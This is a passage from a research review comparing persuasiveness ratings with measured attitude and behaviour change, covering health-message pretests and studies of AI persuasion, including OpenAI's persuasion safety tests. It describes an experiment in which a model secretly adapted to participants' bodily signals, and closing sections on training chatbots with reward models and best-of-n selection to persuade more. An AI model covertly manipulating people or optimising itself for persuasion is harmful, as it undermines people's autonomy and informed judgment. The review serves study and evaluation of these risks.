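So O'Keefe is probably right that intentions are a "convenient and accurate" way to pretest the kinds of messages he reviewed. Their advantage over ratings is probably real but smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

### From a survey to a campaign

A survey experiment also differs from a campaign in who sees the message and how closely they attend to it. Tappin and Hewitt tried to work out whether a public-health campaign with a limited budget should spend some of it on a survey experiment. They needed to know how strongly messages' effects in a survey correlate with the same messages' effects in the field, and how much effects vary between messages, but nobody had measured either well.

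Their best guess for the survey–field correlation was 0.50. They found only one public-health study that had tested the same messages in both a survey and the field. In it, Dai and colleagues tested four text messages about booking a COVID-19 vaccination. In the survey, messages with a video did better, and wording that told people the vaccine was already theirs made little difference. In the field, the wording helped and the video made little difference. Yet the message that came top in the survey, which had both features, was also close to the best in the field. A campaign could therefore have used the survey to pick a reasonably good message, but would have been misled about whether videos work. With four messages and noisy estimates, the study provides little evidence about the size of the correlation.

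Their other evidence came from outside health. In Switzerland, some towns once voted on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship, and survey answers collected ten years later predicted the results with an average correlation of 0.5. Across 12 studies of political behaviour, survey and field effects had a rank correlation of 0.73. These findings don't show how well surveys can pick between messages for the same campaign, which is harder because competent messages on one topic differ much less than immigrants' applications or different political treatments do. Tappin and Hewitt also cited O'Keefe's review, which they took to mean that using self-reported outcomes does not weaken the correlation much.

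Their best guess was that the standard deviation of message effects is 0.40 times the average effect. They reanalysed ten studies of health messages, mostly single lines of text, and found a mean ratio of 0.59 and a median of 0.27. Half of these studies had seven messages or fewer, too few to estimate the standard deviation properly. Three studies of political videos, with far more messages, had a mean ratio of 1.23. The effects of videos may therefore vary more than 0.40 implies, which would make testing them more worthwhile.

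#### What this means for a small experiment

Tappin and Hewitt put the average message's effect at a *d* of 0.10, so a ratio of 0.40 means that messages' effects have a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference in effect between two randomly chosen messages would then have a standard deviation of about 0.057, far below the 0.2 that O'Keefe and Hoeken found for a typical design choice. This weakens the case for a very small experiment. Testing two films on 50 smokers each would identify the better one only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if the standard deviation were 0.2. Ratings would be right 65 per cent of the time, on the generous assumption that they correlate at 0.45 with messages' effects. The experiment would need about 160 people per film to match that.

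Surveying 320 people would still be cheap, at about $240 if each respondent to a three-minute online survey costs $0.75, as Tappin and Hewitt assume. Recruiting only smokers would cost more.

Accuracy falls again between the survey and the broadcast. If survey and field effects correlate at 0.50, a pretest that always identified the better film in the survey would identify the better film in the field about 67 per cent of the time. If ratings are related to field effects only through the attitudes that a survey measures, their correlation of 0.45 with survey effects implies a correlation of about 0.23 with field effects, and the higher-rated film would be the better one in the field 57 per cent of the time.

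### Whether the experiment pays for itself

Tappin and Hewitt took $105,000 as a typical campaign budget, based on the average spend of 376 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. In their smallest pretest, the campaign makes two videos at $1,000 each and tests them on 900 people, for a total of $2,675. A campaign that skips the test makes one video, so testing costs an extra $1,675, or 1.6 per cent of what it would otherwise spend on reaching people.

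The better of two randomly chosen messages is, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation is 0.40 times the average effect, so the winner in a perfect survey would be about 23 per cent more effective than an average message. Half of that advantage, about 11 per cent, would carry over to the field. A survey of 900 people sometimes picks the worse message, which lowers the expected gain to around 6 per cent. Subtracting the cost of the survey leaves about 4 per cent, which is what Tappin and Hewitt found from thousands of simulated pretests. For a typical campaign, that means about 1,200 more people whose attitudes change and about 700 more vaccinations.

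The result depends heavily on the guesses. With pessimistic values (a survey–field correlation of 0.20, and half the average effect and half the spread), the same pretest reduces the campaign's impact by 2 per cent. With optimistic values, it raises it by 21 per cent. A bigger test, of seven videos on 4,500 people, would be the best choice under the best guesses, adding 8 per cent, but would reduce impact by 8 per cent under the pessimistic values. Paying a consultant $10,000 to run the test would cancel the gain for a campaign of this size, though not for one with several times the budget.

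"Probably worth it" is a fair summary for a $105,000 campaign. The small test is the safer choice, mostly because the possible losses are small.

The vaccination figures also assume that about 60% of people who change their stated view go on to get vaccinated. Other research puts this rate between 33% and 55%. A lower rate would reduce the estimated number of vaccinations but wouldn't affect the choice of message, as long as the rate is the same for every message. But if some messages are better at changing opinions and others at getting people to act on opinions they already hold, relying on a survey of attitudes could lead to the wrong choice.

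### When messages change attitudes but not behaviour

Some messages change attitudes without any visible effect on behaviour. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known climate messaging strategies on 13,544 participants. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none detectably increased donations to environmental causes.

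Field campaigns have disappointed as well. In 2024, Thad Kousser and colleagues ran a campaign to raise trust in elections among conservative voters in Texas. It raised neither turnout nor general confidence, although similar messages had had large effects in survey experiments (Scimex, *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*). Carnes and Henderson (2025), in *Not Getting the Message on Climate?*, point to attention as a central obstacle, because people in a survey read what is put in front of them, while people who receive a postcard may throw it away. Inattention weakens every message, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to run a campaign, but it affects the choice between two messages only if one is better at getting noticed.

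### An AI experiment with real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) is the most direct challenge to using attitudes as a guide to what people do. The researchers paid UK adults to chat with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade each person to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as recycling. Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. They could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

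The first study had 8,000 participants and 15 persuasion conditions, which paired each of five AI models with each of three kinds of instruction. The model was told to give facts about the petition's issue, to give facts about the organisation behind the petition, or to follow a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. The second study had 9,950 participants and tested eight persuasion strategies on about 1,000 people each. These included giving facts about the issue, stirring up emotion, getting people to plan when and how they would act, and leading them through a series of small commitments. A combined strategy let the model use any of the others.

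The conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also increased support for the petitions, but the conditions that raised support most did not raise signing most.

| Correlation across conditions | Study 1 (15 conditions) | Study 2 (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Self-reported learning and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
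| Self-reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

By the sign formula, correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 mean that the condition with the larger effect on support would also have the larger effect on signing in about 52 and 56 per cent of pairs, respectively. Effects on support therefore predict effects on signing no better than ratings predict attitude change.

These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few conditions. With eight conditions, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. Pooling the two studies gives an interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.5, which excludes the 0.84 from O'Keefe's review but only just excludes a moderate positive link. Noise in the signing effects could also hide a link, particularly in the first study, which had only about 430 people per condition. Noise is a smaller problem in the second study, where the test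 for differences between the eight strategies' effects on signing gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Roughly 70 per cent of the variation between strategies was therefore real.

The results for the information strategy are more convincing than the correlations. In the first study, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for the random prompts, but the two raised signing about equally (12 and 13 points). In the second study, the same instruction was among the best of the eight at raising support but the worst at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with an average of about 20 for the others and 23.7 for the combined strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues had noticed the pattern in the first study and registered the analysis in advance for the second, so they are unlikely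 to have found it by searching the data.

Someone who wanted signatures but tested the strategies on attitudes could therefore easily have chosen the one that was worst at getting them. Even that strategy would have been far better than no conversation, since all eight increased signing. Their effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points, while their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

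#### How this fits with O'Keefe's review

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising people are different processes. In their exploratory analysis, the effects on support came mainly from people who didn't already support the petition, and the effects on signing came mainly from people who did. A supporter of proportional representation has little to learn from facts in its favour, but might sign if someone asks her to do it now. A sceptic might be impressed by the facts but not care enough to sign, which means giving his email address. A strategy that works well on supporters can therefore rank differently on the two outcomes from one that works well on sceptics.

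That would also explain much of the difference from O'Keefe's review. He mostly compared different ways for a message to make its case, and a better case plausibly improves both attitudes and action. The AI experiment included strategies meant to produce action directly, such as asking people to make a plan, which could increase signing without changing anyone's opinion of the cause. O'Keefe's review is therefore more relevant to a campaign choosing between two arguments, while the AI experiment is closer to a choice between an argument and a call to action.

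The AI experiment measured attitudes by asking participants how much they supported the petition, but it didn't ask how likely they were to sign it. O'Keefe's best results were for intentions, so the experiment doesn't test his recommendation to pretest with them. A question about signing may well have ranked the strategies better.

Random error shared by the two measures is unlikely to explain the gap between the two sets of results. The AI experiment measured support and signatures in the same people, which should have raised the correlation if it had any effect. The participants were also paid to pay attention, and signing a petition takes very little effort. The link between attitudes and behaviour might be different for quitting smoking, which is difficult and takes months.

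The AI result may apply to the agency's two films. Suppose the informational film is better at convincing smokers who doubt that quitting helps mental health, and the testimonial is better at getting those who already want to quit to try. The informational film would then do better on a question about beliefs, while the testimonial might lead to more quit attempts. Asking smokers whether they plan to quit in the next month would be a better test than asking how harmful they think smoking is, and it would cost no more.

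### A self-report that did track attitude change

The AI experiment also contains evidence in favour of self-reports. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they had learned new information. Conditions with higher average ratings had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. These figures compare conditions rather than people, and most studies of ratings don't make that comparison. If the correlations are accurate, then in more than 80 per cent of pairs of conditions, the one whose participants reported learning more would also have changed more minds.

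There are reasons to expect less from ratings of persuasiveness. Participants were reporting their own learning and didn't have to judge whether the model was convincing. The researchers also designed the conditions to differ in how many facts the model supplied, so learning varied widely between them. Two anti-smoking films with similar amounts of information might get nearly equal learning scores and still differ in their effects. The second study had only eight conditions, so the interval around 0.85 is wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97.

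Self-reported learning had no detectable relation to signing. Participants in the second study also rated how strongly they had experienced the processes the strategies targeted, such as emotion or planning. The combined strategy scored high on nearly all of them and produced the most signatures, which hints that a broader set of questions might track action better than learning does. That is only one strategy out of eight, however. A campaign that picked its conversation by how much people said they had learned would probably have chosen the one that produced the fewest signatures.

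## What do ratings show in studies of AI persuasion?

Researchers measure how persuasive language models are in two ways. Some ask people to rate a text that a model wrote, and others ask people about its subject to see whether reading the text changes their answers. When people rate texts, AI often beats human writers, sometimes by a wide margin, unless readers think a machine wrote the text. But when researchers measure agreement, AI and humans are about equally persuasive, and telling readers that an AI wrote the message makes little difference.

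### Rating what a model wrote

*Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak et al., 2023) was one of the early experiments, and it used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Participants rated pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3 or by people. According to *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), participants often found the AI messages more persuasive, except when a label identified them as AI-generated. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. It also measured perceived message effectiveness, as the tobacco studies did, so it can't show whether anyone became more willing to get vaccinated.

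Later models also get good ratings. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better* compared texts by OpenAI's GPT-4o with texts by lay writers in four experiments. Readers found the model's texts easier to read, more likely to be true and more likeable, although the human texts were easier to read by objective measures. The pattern held when the researchers matched the texts for reading ease, and when they also matched the arguments. They suggest that ease of reading could contribute to the persuasiveness of AI text. Ratings can't confirm this hypothesis because, in McGuire's terms, ease of reading belongs to reception and persuasion to yielding, which ratings don't establish.

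Computational linguists usually ask annotators which of two arguments is better instead of having them rate each one on a scale, because people answer comparisons more consistently. Such comparisons also supply training data for reward models. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, asked "Which argumentative text do you find more convincing?" about 1,000 pairs of English and German arguments, many of them from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of an issue. GPT-4o had rewritten some of the arguments to be more or less emotional without changing their content. In more than half the cases, the change in emotion made no difference to which argument annotators preferred. Otherwise, emotion helped more often than it hurt.

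Chen and Eger avoided showing the emotional and toned-down versions of an argument side by side, to limit the influence of annotators' existing beliefs about whether emotion should make an argument convincing. This precaution makes sense only if judgments of convincingness can reflect people's beliefs about what makes a good argument as well as their reactions to the text. Comparing two texts also doesn't show whether either one persuaded the reader. Someone who reads two speeches in favour of a bill she opposes may find one clearly better and still oppose the bill.

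### Replies on ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The poster awards a "delta" to a comment that succeeds. These deltas give researchers a record of changed minds, but OpenAI's tests based on the forum don't use them.

OpenAI (2024) described a test of persuasion in the system card for its o1 models, a document about their safety tests. Evaluators rated how persuasive replies to posts on the forum ChangeMyView were, using a five-point scale. Forum users wrote some of the replies, and OpenAI's models wrote the others. OpenAI then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one. For GPT-4o and the o1 models, this was about 80 to 90 per cent, which OpenAI described as the top 80–90th percentile of humans. It reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores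 above the 95th percentile.

In another test, people read two persuasive political texts by different models as if on social media and chose the one they found more persuasive. In both tests, people judged the text and were not asked their own opinion on the issue.

OpenAI kept measuring persuasion this way into 2025. Its *o3 mini system card* mentions two persuasion evaluations with human raters, which the company ran on a nearly finished version of the model and judged still valid for the released one. Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* quotes the card as again placing OpenAI's models within the top 80–90th percentile.

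#### What the percentile means

If the scores of both kinds of reply follow bell curves of the same width, the probability *P* that a random model reply beats a random human one corresponds to a standardised difference of

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An 80 per cent chance gives a *d* of about 1.2, and a 90 per cent chance gives about 1.8. These are enormous gaps next to the 0.2 that typically separates two versions of a message in measured persuasion. But they are gaps in ratings, like the huge gaps in the study by Tripp and colleagues between anti-smoking messages and a text about television.

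The human replies are also a weak baseline. In the forum data that Dönmez and Falenska analysed, 7,254 of 864,890 comments counted as opinion-changing, which is fewer than 1 in 100. OpenAI may have sampled its human replies differently, but a random forum reply is not written by someone chosen for skill at persuasion. The percentile also doesn't depend on how good the better reply was, so a model reply rated 2 beats a human reply rated 1.

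#### Comparing AI replies with comments that worked

Dönmez and Falenska set a harder test by pairing a successful human comment on each of 100 posts from the forum with a reply by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4o. Three crowdworkers chose the message in each pair that they thought was more likely to change the poster's view. The majority chose the GPT-3.5 reply in 83 of the 100 pairs.

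So the crowdworkers usually preferred a GPT-3.5 reply that the poster had never seen to a comment that had changed the poster's mind. They may have been right, because the poster might have found that reply even more convincing. But they were guessing about a stranger, and Dönmez and Falenska accept that "they can only speculate on the argument's persuasiveness". Broockman and colleagues found that laypeople did little better than chance at predicting the effects of political messages.

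The design may also have favoured the model. When a poster awarded a delta, the researchers counted all of that commenter's earlier comments in the same thread as opinion-changing. Some of the human texts were therefore probably early comments in an exchange that persuaded the poster only later, and crowdworkers saw them without the rest of the exchange. GPT-3.5 wrote each reply to stand alone, after being told in its prompt that it had one chance to change the poster's view.

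Dönmez and Falenska also used automatic classifiers to look for social features in the comments, such as conveying knowledge or expressing trust in the reader. Compared with other human comments, the successful ones had 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge and 58 per cent higher odds of appealing to similarity. The three models did less of both than the successful commenters, but almost all of their replies expressed trust, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". The crowdworkers preferred GPT-3.5 by about the same margin whether the human comment relied on knowledge or on trust. Conveying knowledge, the feature most strongly associated with changed minds, therefore seems to have made little difference to their choice, but the comparison is rough because there were only 25 pairs for each combination of features.

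Crowdworkers also tended to choose the reply they agreed with. In 42 cases they agreed with only one of the two replies, and in 37 of those they judged that one more likely to change the poster's view. They may have favored replies that matched what they already believed, much as smokers who already want to quit rate anti-smoking films higher. Or a good argument may have both persuaded them and earned their vote. Dönmez and Falenska asked crowdworkers whether they agreed with the post before they read the replies, but not afterwards, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

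The two ChangeMyView tests gave very different results for GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's test, it scored at about the 38th percentile, so a random human reply would usually beat it. In the other, it beat delta-winning comments 83 per cent of the time. The prompts, raters and questions all differed, and the versions of the model may have differed too. If such differences could move one model from below the average comment to well above delta-winning ones, neither score is a safe measure of how many minds the model would change.

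### Labels that say an AI wrote the message

Several governments have considered requiring labels on AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act requires them. Whether labels appear to make AI messages less persuasive depends on what researchers measure. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of news, health messages, donation requests and social media posts in which people preferred human content to AI content, partly because they considered AI less trustworthy or accurate.

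In the master's thesis *Perceived Persuasiveness of AI-Generated vs. Human-Written Texts Among Ukrainian Young Adults*, Tuzko (2026) found a similar penalty without labels. 123 people each rated four texts without being told who had written them. Human and AI texts received similar ratings, but texts that readers believed to be AI-written scored lower, whether or not the guess was right. Excluding people who were unsure, only 52 per cent of guesses were right. Since readers formed these beliefs themselves, finding a text flat and unconvincing may have led them to conclude that a machine wrote it, rather than the reverse.

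In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people had four conversations each with a language model. In some, the model secretly adapted to signals from the participant's body. Before the researchers revealed the sensing, the adapted conversations scored 3.75 for persuasiveness on average, against 2.33 for the others. Afterward, the gap shrank to 0.33, which could have been due to chance, and ratings fell overall. The conversations after the disclosure were always the later ones, so repetition may explain some of the fall. People may also rate a conversation lower once they learn how it worked, whether or not they keep any opinion it led them to.

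#### An experiment that measured agreement

Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans how far they agreed with a policy proposal, from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message of about 100 words in its favour. The proposals concerned geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers picked them at random from 56 claims that the AI developer Anthropic had compiled in 2024 for its own persuasion test, which also compared people's agreement before and after reading. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told a random third of the participants that the message came from an expert AI model and another third that it came from a human policy expert. The rest saw no label.

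| Label | Average rise in agreement (points) | Rated accuracy of the message (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 |
| Human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 |
| None | 9.4 | 63.9 |

Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average, and none of the differences between labels was significant. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so the result can't be explained by people ignoring or doubting the labels.

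The study had no group that read nothing, so some of the 9.74 points may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see, especially as the second question reminded them of their first answer. This affects all three groups alike and shouldn't distort the comparison between labels. However, that comparison is less precise than the paper's title suggests. Relative to the human label, the 95 per cent interval runs from a penalty of 2.9 points to an advantage of 0.8, so the AI label could have removed as much as a quarter of the message's effect. Most human-written text would carry no label under a labelling law, and relative to no label the largest plausible penalty is 1.7 points. Reliably detecting a one-point penalty would take about 3,700 people per label, roughly seven times as many as Gallegos and colleagues had.

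The AI label made no significant difference to persuasion or to participants' ratings of the message's accuracy, which suggests that labels don't always lower ratings. Other features of the experiment may explain why its results differ from those of earlier rating studies. The label described the AI as an expert, the messages consisted mostly of statistics and quotations, and few participants are likely to have had strong feelings about importing drugs. The earlier studies could still be right that labels make messages seem less convincing, since a message's accuracy is different from its convincingness.

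#### What a direct test would need

These studies used different messages, labels and participants. To find out whether a label affects ratings more than attitudes, researchers would have to measure both for the same messages. They could randomly assign people to see the AI label or the human label, then ask half of each group how convincing the message was and the other half what they thought of the policy. Splitting the groups matters because people who have just called a message unconvincing may feel obliged to report that it didn't change their minds.

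If the label lowered ratings by 0.2 standard deviations and did not change attitudes, a study would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total, to detect the difference between the two effects. Measuring attitudes beforehand would reduce that number. Adding a group that read nothing would show how much of the change came from the message, and the study would need more than four messages for its results to generalise. It should also compare a plain "AI-generated" label with one that calls the AI an expert, since a law would probably require only the plain label.

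#### The source for separating quality from persuasion

Gallegos and colleagues justified measuring attitudes by stating that ratings of the quality of political content are "not necessarily associated with" its persuasiveness. For this claim they cite only Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), a book about how information changes minds about politics, and they give no figure from it. O'Keefe's review of message pairs would have been enough to support such a modest claim. But neither source shows how often ratings fail to match persuasiveness for text written by AI.

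### What people say persuaded them

Researchers can also ask people directly what changed their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts* after an experiment where they varied what an AI said, which lets researchers check people's explanations against the experiment's results.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a GPT-4 model that tried to talk them out of it, and rated their confidence again. In the standard version, confidence fell by 10.9 points. The researchers also tested seven variations on randomly chosen participants, 1,290 people in all. The table shows five of these variations.

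| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs but doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gives much shorter answers | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The conversation is set up as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. A further experiment with 903 people added a control group that discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group and by 14.6 points among people who had the standard conversation, so answering the question twice can't explain most of the fall.

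After the first experiment, participants whose belief had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what they had found persuasive, and the others explained why the AI hadn't persuaded them. GPT-4o then sorted 1,058 explanations into themes. People who had changed their minds overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

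The participants' explanations match the experiment, which found that facts mattered most and that removing them reduced the effect by about two-thirds. But the randomised comparison is what makes this conclusion credible, and the explanations add little to it. The researchers left out the explanations of people who had talked to the AI without facts, so everyone they counted had been given plenty of facts. People can only name something they received, and facts made up much of what the AI wrote. They might also have credited the evidence because it is the respectable answer, even if the AI's patience or confidence had persuaded them.

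The reasons given by people who hadn't changed their minds fit the experiment's results less well. They complained of a lack of depth, too little evidence and bias. Yet belief fell at least as much as in the standard version when the AI's answers were half as long and contained about a third fewer factual claims. It fell slightly less when participants knew in advance that the AI meant to persuade them, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so brevity and bias may have mattered somewhat. More depth might also have persuaded the people who complained, even though the average participant didn't need it.

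People may have overlooked the role of their trust in AI. Few credited it with changing their minds, but Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the AI's effect was about 2.1 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. The experiments didn't assign trust at random, so trusting people may have differed in other ways. Still, people can't easily tell how much their attitude towards the speaker contributed, because they never hear the same argument with less trust.

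In the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes changed more in conditions where participants reported learning more. This result and the conspiracy study suggest that people can often recognise when information is what persuades them. Neither gives much reason to think that people can explain why persuasion failed, or judge how well a message would work on someone else.

### AI against humans, outcome by outcome

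Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched up to May 2025 and pooled seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders. The studies included 17,422 participants and 12 effects. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.09), so AI and humans were about equally persuasive.

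When a study had several outcomes, the researchers chose the one closest to real change in belief or behaviour. They used ratings only when there was nothing else.

| What participants did | Effects | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an attitude, such as support for a policy | 8 | 15,083 |
| Rated the message | 2 | 1,245 |
| Complied with the persuader in a quiz | 1 | 708 |
| Reported an intention | 1 | 386 |

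Both rating effects come from the vaccination study by Karinshak and colleagues. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether results differed by AI model, subject, and whether people read a message or had a conversation, but not by type of outcome. Comparing their outcome categories wouldn't have isolated the ratings, because they classified perceived message effectiveness as an attitude.

Their figures still allow a partial answer. They fitted a model that estimates the AI's advantage over humans by adding up coefficients for these three features. Only the vaccination study tested GPT-3 models on health with single messages, so its average result can be recovered by adding 0.44 for the baseline, −0.49 for single messages and 0.22 for the older models. The sum is an AI advantage of 0.17 standard deviations in ratings. A study that tested GPT-4 on health, also with single messages, measured policy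 support and intentions instead, and its sum is −0.05.

This also explains why GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 in the combined model, although GPT-4 is newer and more capable. Based on how the researchers' list codes the studies, the coefficient for that difference, 0.22, is the gap between these two health studies. One of them measured ratings and the other measured attitudes and intentions, so the gap may have nothing to do with the models. Hölbling and colleagues warned that the combined model had too many terms for so few studies.

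The gap is consistent with ratings overstating how persuasive AI text is, but two studies can't establish this, because they also used different models and different kinds of message. Judging by the sample sizes, the two rating effects carry about 15 per cent of the weight, and removing them would lower the overall average only from 0.02 to roughly zero.

### Which conclusions survive

The ten effects based on measured change rather than ratings support the claim that AI can match human persuaders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise write in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. However, the newest model in the meta-analysis is Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and results varied a lot between studies, so the average may not hold for current models or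 for every setting.

The finding that facts drive the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs also holds, because it comes from a randomised comparison of beliefs before and after. Readers seem to like AI text, but those studies provide no evidence that liking it makes them agree with it. There is also little support for the idea that AI labels would protect people from persuasion. Labels lower ratings, but the one experiment here that tested them on attitudes found no significant effect, though it couldn't rule out a modest one.

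OpenAI's percentile is harder to judge. A score in the 80s may be consistent with a meta-analysis that found no advantage, because the two figures use different scales. OpenAI compared replies with one another, while the meta-analysis expresses the gap relative to how much people's attitudes vary, which is far more than the effects of messages do. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess was that the effects of health messages have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the effects of forum replies vary as little, and AI replies really did change minds more than 80 to 90 per cent of human replies would, the AI's average advantage in attitudes would be only about 0.05 to 0.07, which lies inside the interval that Hölbling and colleagues found. If the effects vary more, as they well might on an open forum, the advantage would be larger and easier to detect.

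So measured change neither confirms nor refutes the claim that these models are more persuasive than most people. But the ratings don't justify reading the 80th or 90th percentile as a large effect on opinion. OpenAI could test the claim with a small change to its ChangeMyView test. It could recruit people who share the poster's opinion, ask how far they agree with it, show each of them one human or AI reply, and then ask again. With 3,000 people, about the number of ratings in the current test, it could reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or a smaller one if people's first answers predicted their later ones well.

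## What does a model learn when it is trained on persuasiveness judgments?

OpenAI collected ratings of its models' replies to find out how persuasive the models were. Developers can also train a model on such ratings to make it more persuasive. The model learns to write replies that people rate highly, but whether it also changes more minds depends on how closely the ratings match the replies' real effects.

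Researchers have trained models on ratings, choices between two texts, measured changes in belief, and the reactions of a second language model that plays the listener. Two experiments tested the resulting models on people, and both had trained them on measured changes in belief. These experiments show what training on a good label can achieve, but the likely gain from training on ratings has to be estimated by calculation.

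### From a judgment to a training signal

Suppose the anti-smoking agency wants a chatbot that encourages smokers to quit. A language model can write hundreds of different replies to the same question, far more than anyone can check. The agency could show people a few thousand pairs of replies, ask which is more convincing, and use the answers to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Reward models trained on choices usually assume that

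P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training moves the scores until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices as well as possible. If the agency has numbers instead of choices, such as how far each smoker's attitude moved, it can train the reward model to predict the number.

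The agency could then use best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n replies and sends the one with the highest score. This leaves the chatbot unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring replies more often. Preference optimisation needs no reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on pairs in which people have marked one output as better, while limiting how much the chatbot changes from its original version (*It Helps to Take a Second Opinion*, 2025). The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the chatbot learns to imitate a set of examples.

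People often disagree about which of two arguments is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged pairs of arguments, and two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56 per cent of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that noisier labels make a trained model perform worse on new cases. Errors that judges share are a bigger problem, because pooling thousands of labels in training reduces the effect of random disagreement but doesn't remove shared errors. If people consistently overrate polished replies, more labels will only make the chatbot more polished.

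### What a weak label costs

Suppose that the true effects of the replies a chatbot could send follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and that the label correlates with them at ρ. A reply whose label is z standard deviations above average then has an expected effect ρ × τ × z above average. The highest of n labels lies some distance above the mean, E(n), which is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. Choosing the reply with the highest label therefore gains

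gain = ρ × τ × E(n)

E(n) is about 0.56 for two replies, 1.63 for 12 and 2.51 for 100. The table uses a τ of 40 per cent of the average effect, which is Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for vaccination messages, and shows the gain as a share of that average.

| Correlation between label and true effect (ρ) | Best of 2 | Best of 12 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 25% |
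| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 65% | 100% |

O'Keefe's count of message pairs implies a ρ of about 0.25 for ratings. At that value, choosing the best of 12 replies by rating would make the chatbot 16 per cent more persuasive, a quarter of the gain from a perfect label. Generating more replies is a poor substitute for a better label, because with a ρ of 0.25 the chatbot would need about 1,000 replies each time to match the gain from 12 replies with a ρ of 0.5.

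The 40 per cent figure comes from short vaccine messages, and nobody knows whether it applies to a chatbot's replies. Replies that one model writes to the same person are probably more alike than messages from different writers, and if their effects vary half as much, every gain in the table halves. The formula also assumes that the relation between label and effect holds for the highest-scoring replies, which are the ones selection picks. The relation may be weaker for those replies.

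Measured change is the better label mainly when there are many labels to pool. Differences between messages make up about 4 per cent of the variance in ratings but only about 1 per cent of the variance in attitudes. One person's rating therefore correlates with a message's average rating at √0.04, or 0.20, and one person's measured attitude correlates with the message's effect at √0.01, or 0.10. Even if average ratings correlate with effects at 0.45, the more generous estimate, one person's rating correlates with a message's effect at only 0.20 × 0.45, or 0.09, so a single label of either kind is about equally weak. Pooling thousands of ratings can't raise the correlation above 0.45, but pooling thousands of attitude measurements can bring it close to 1.

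### Choosing replies by measured belief change

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict the change in a participant's belief from the conversation so far. The training data came from 56,283 conversations in which a language model had tried to persuade a UK adult on one of 707 political issues. Participants had reported their agreement on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation.

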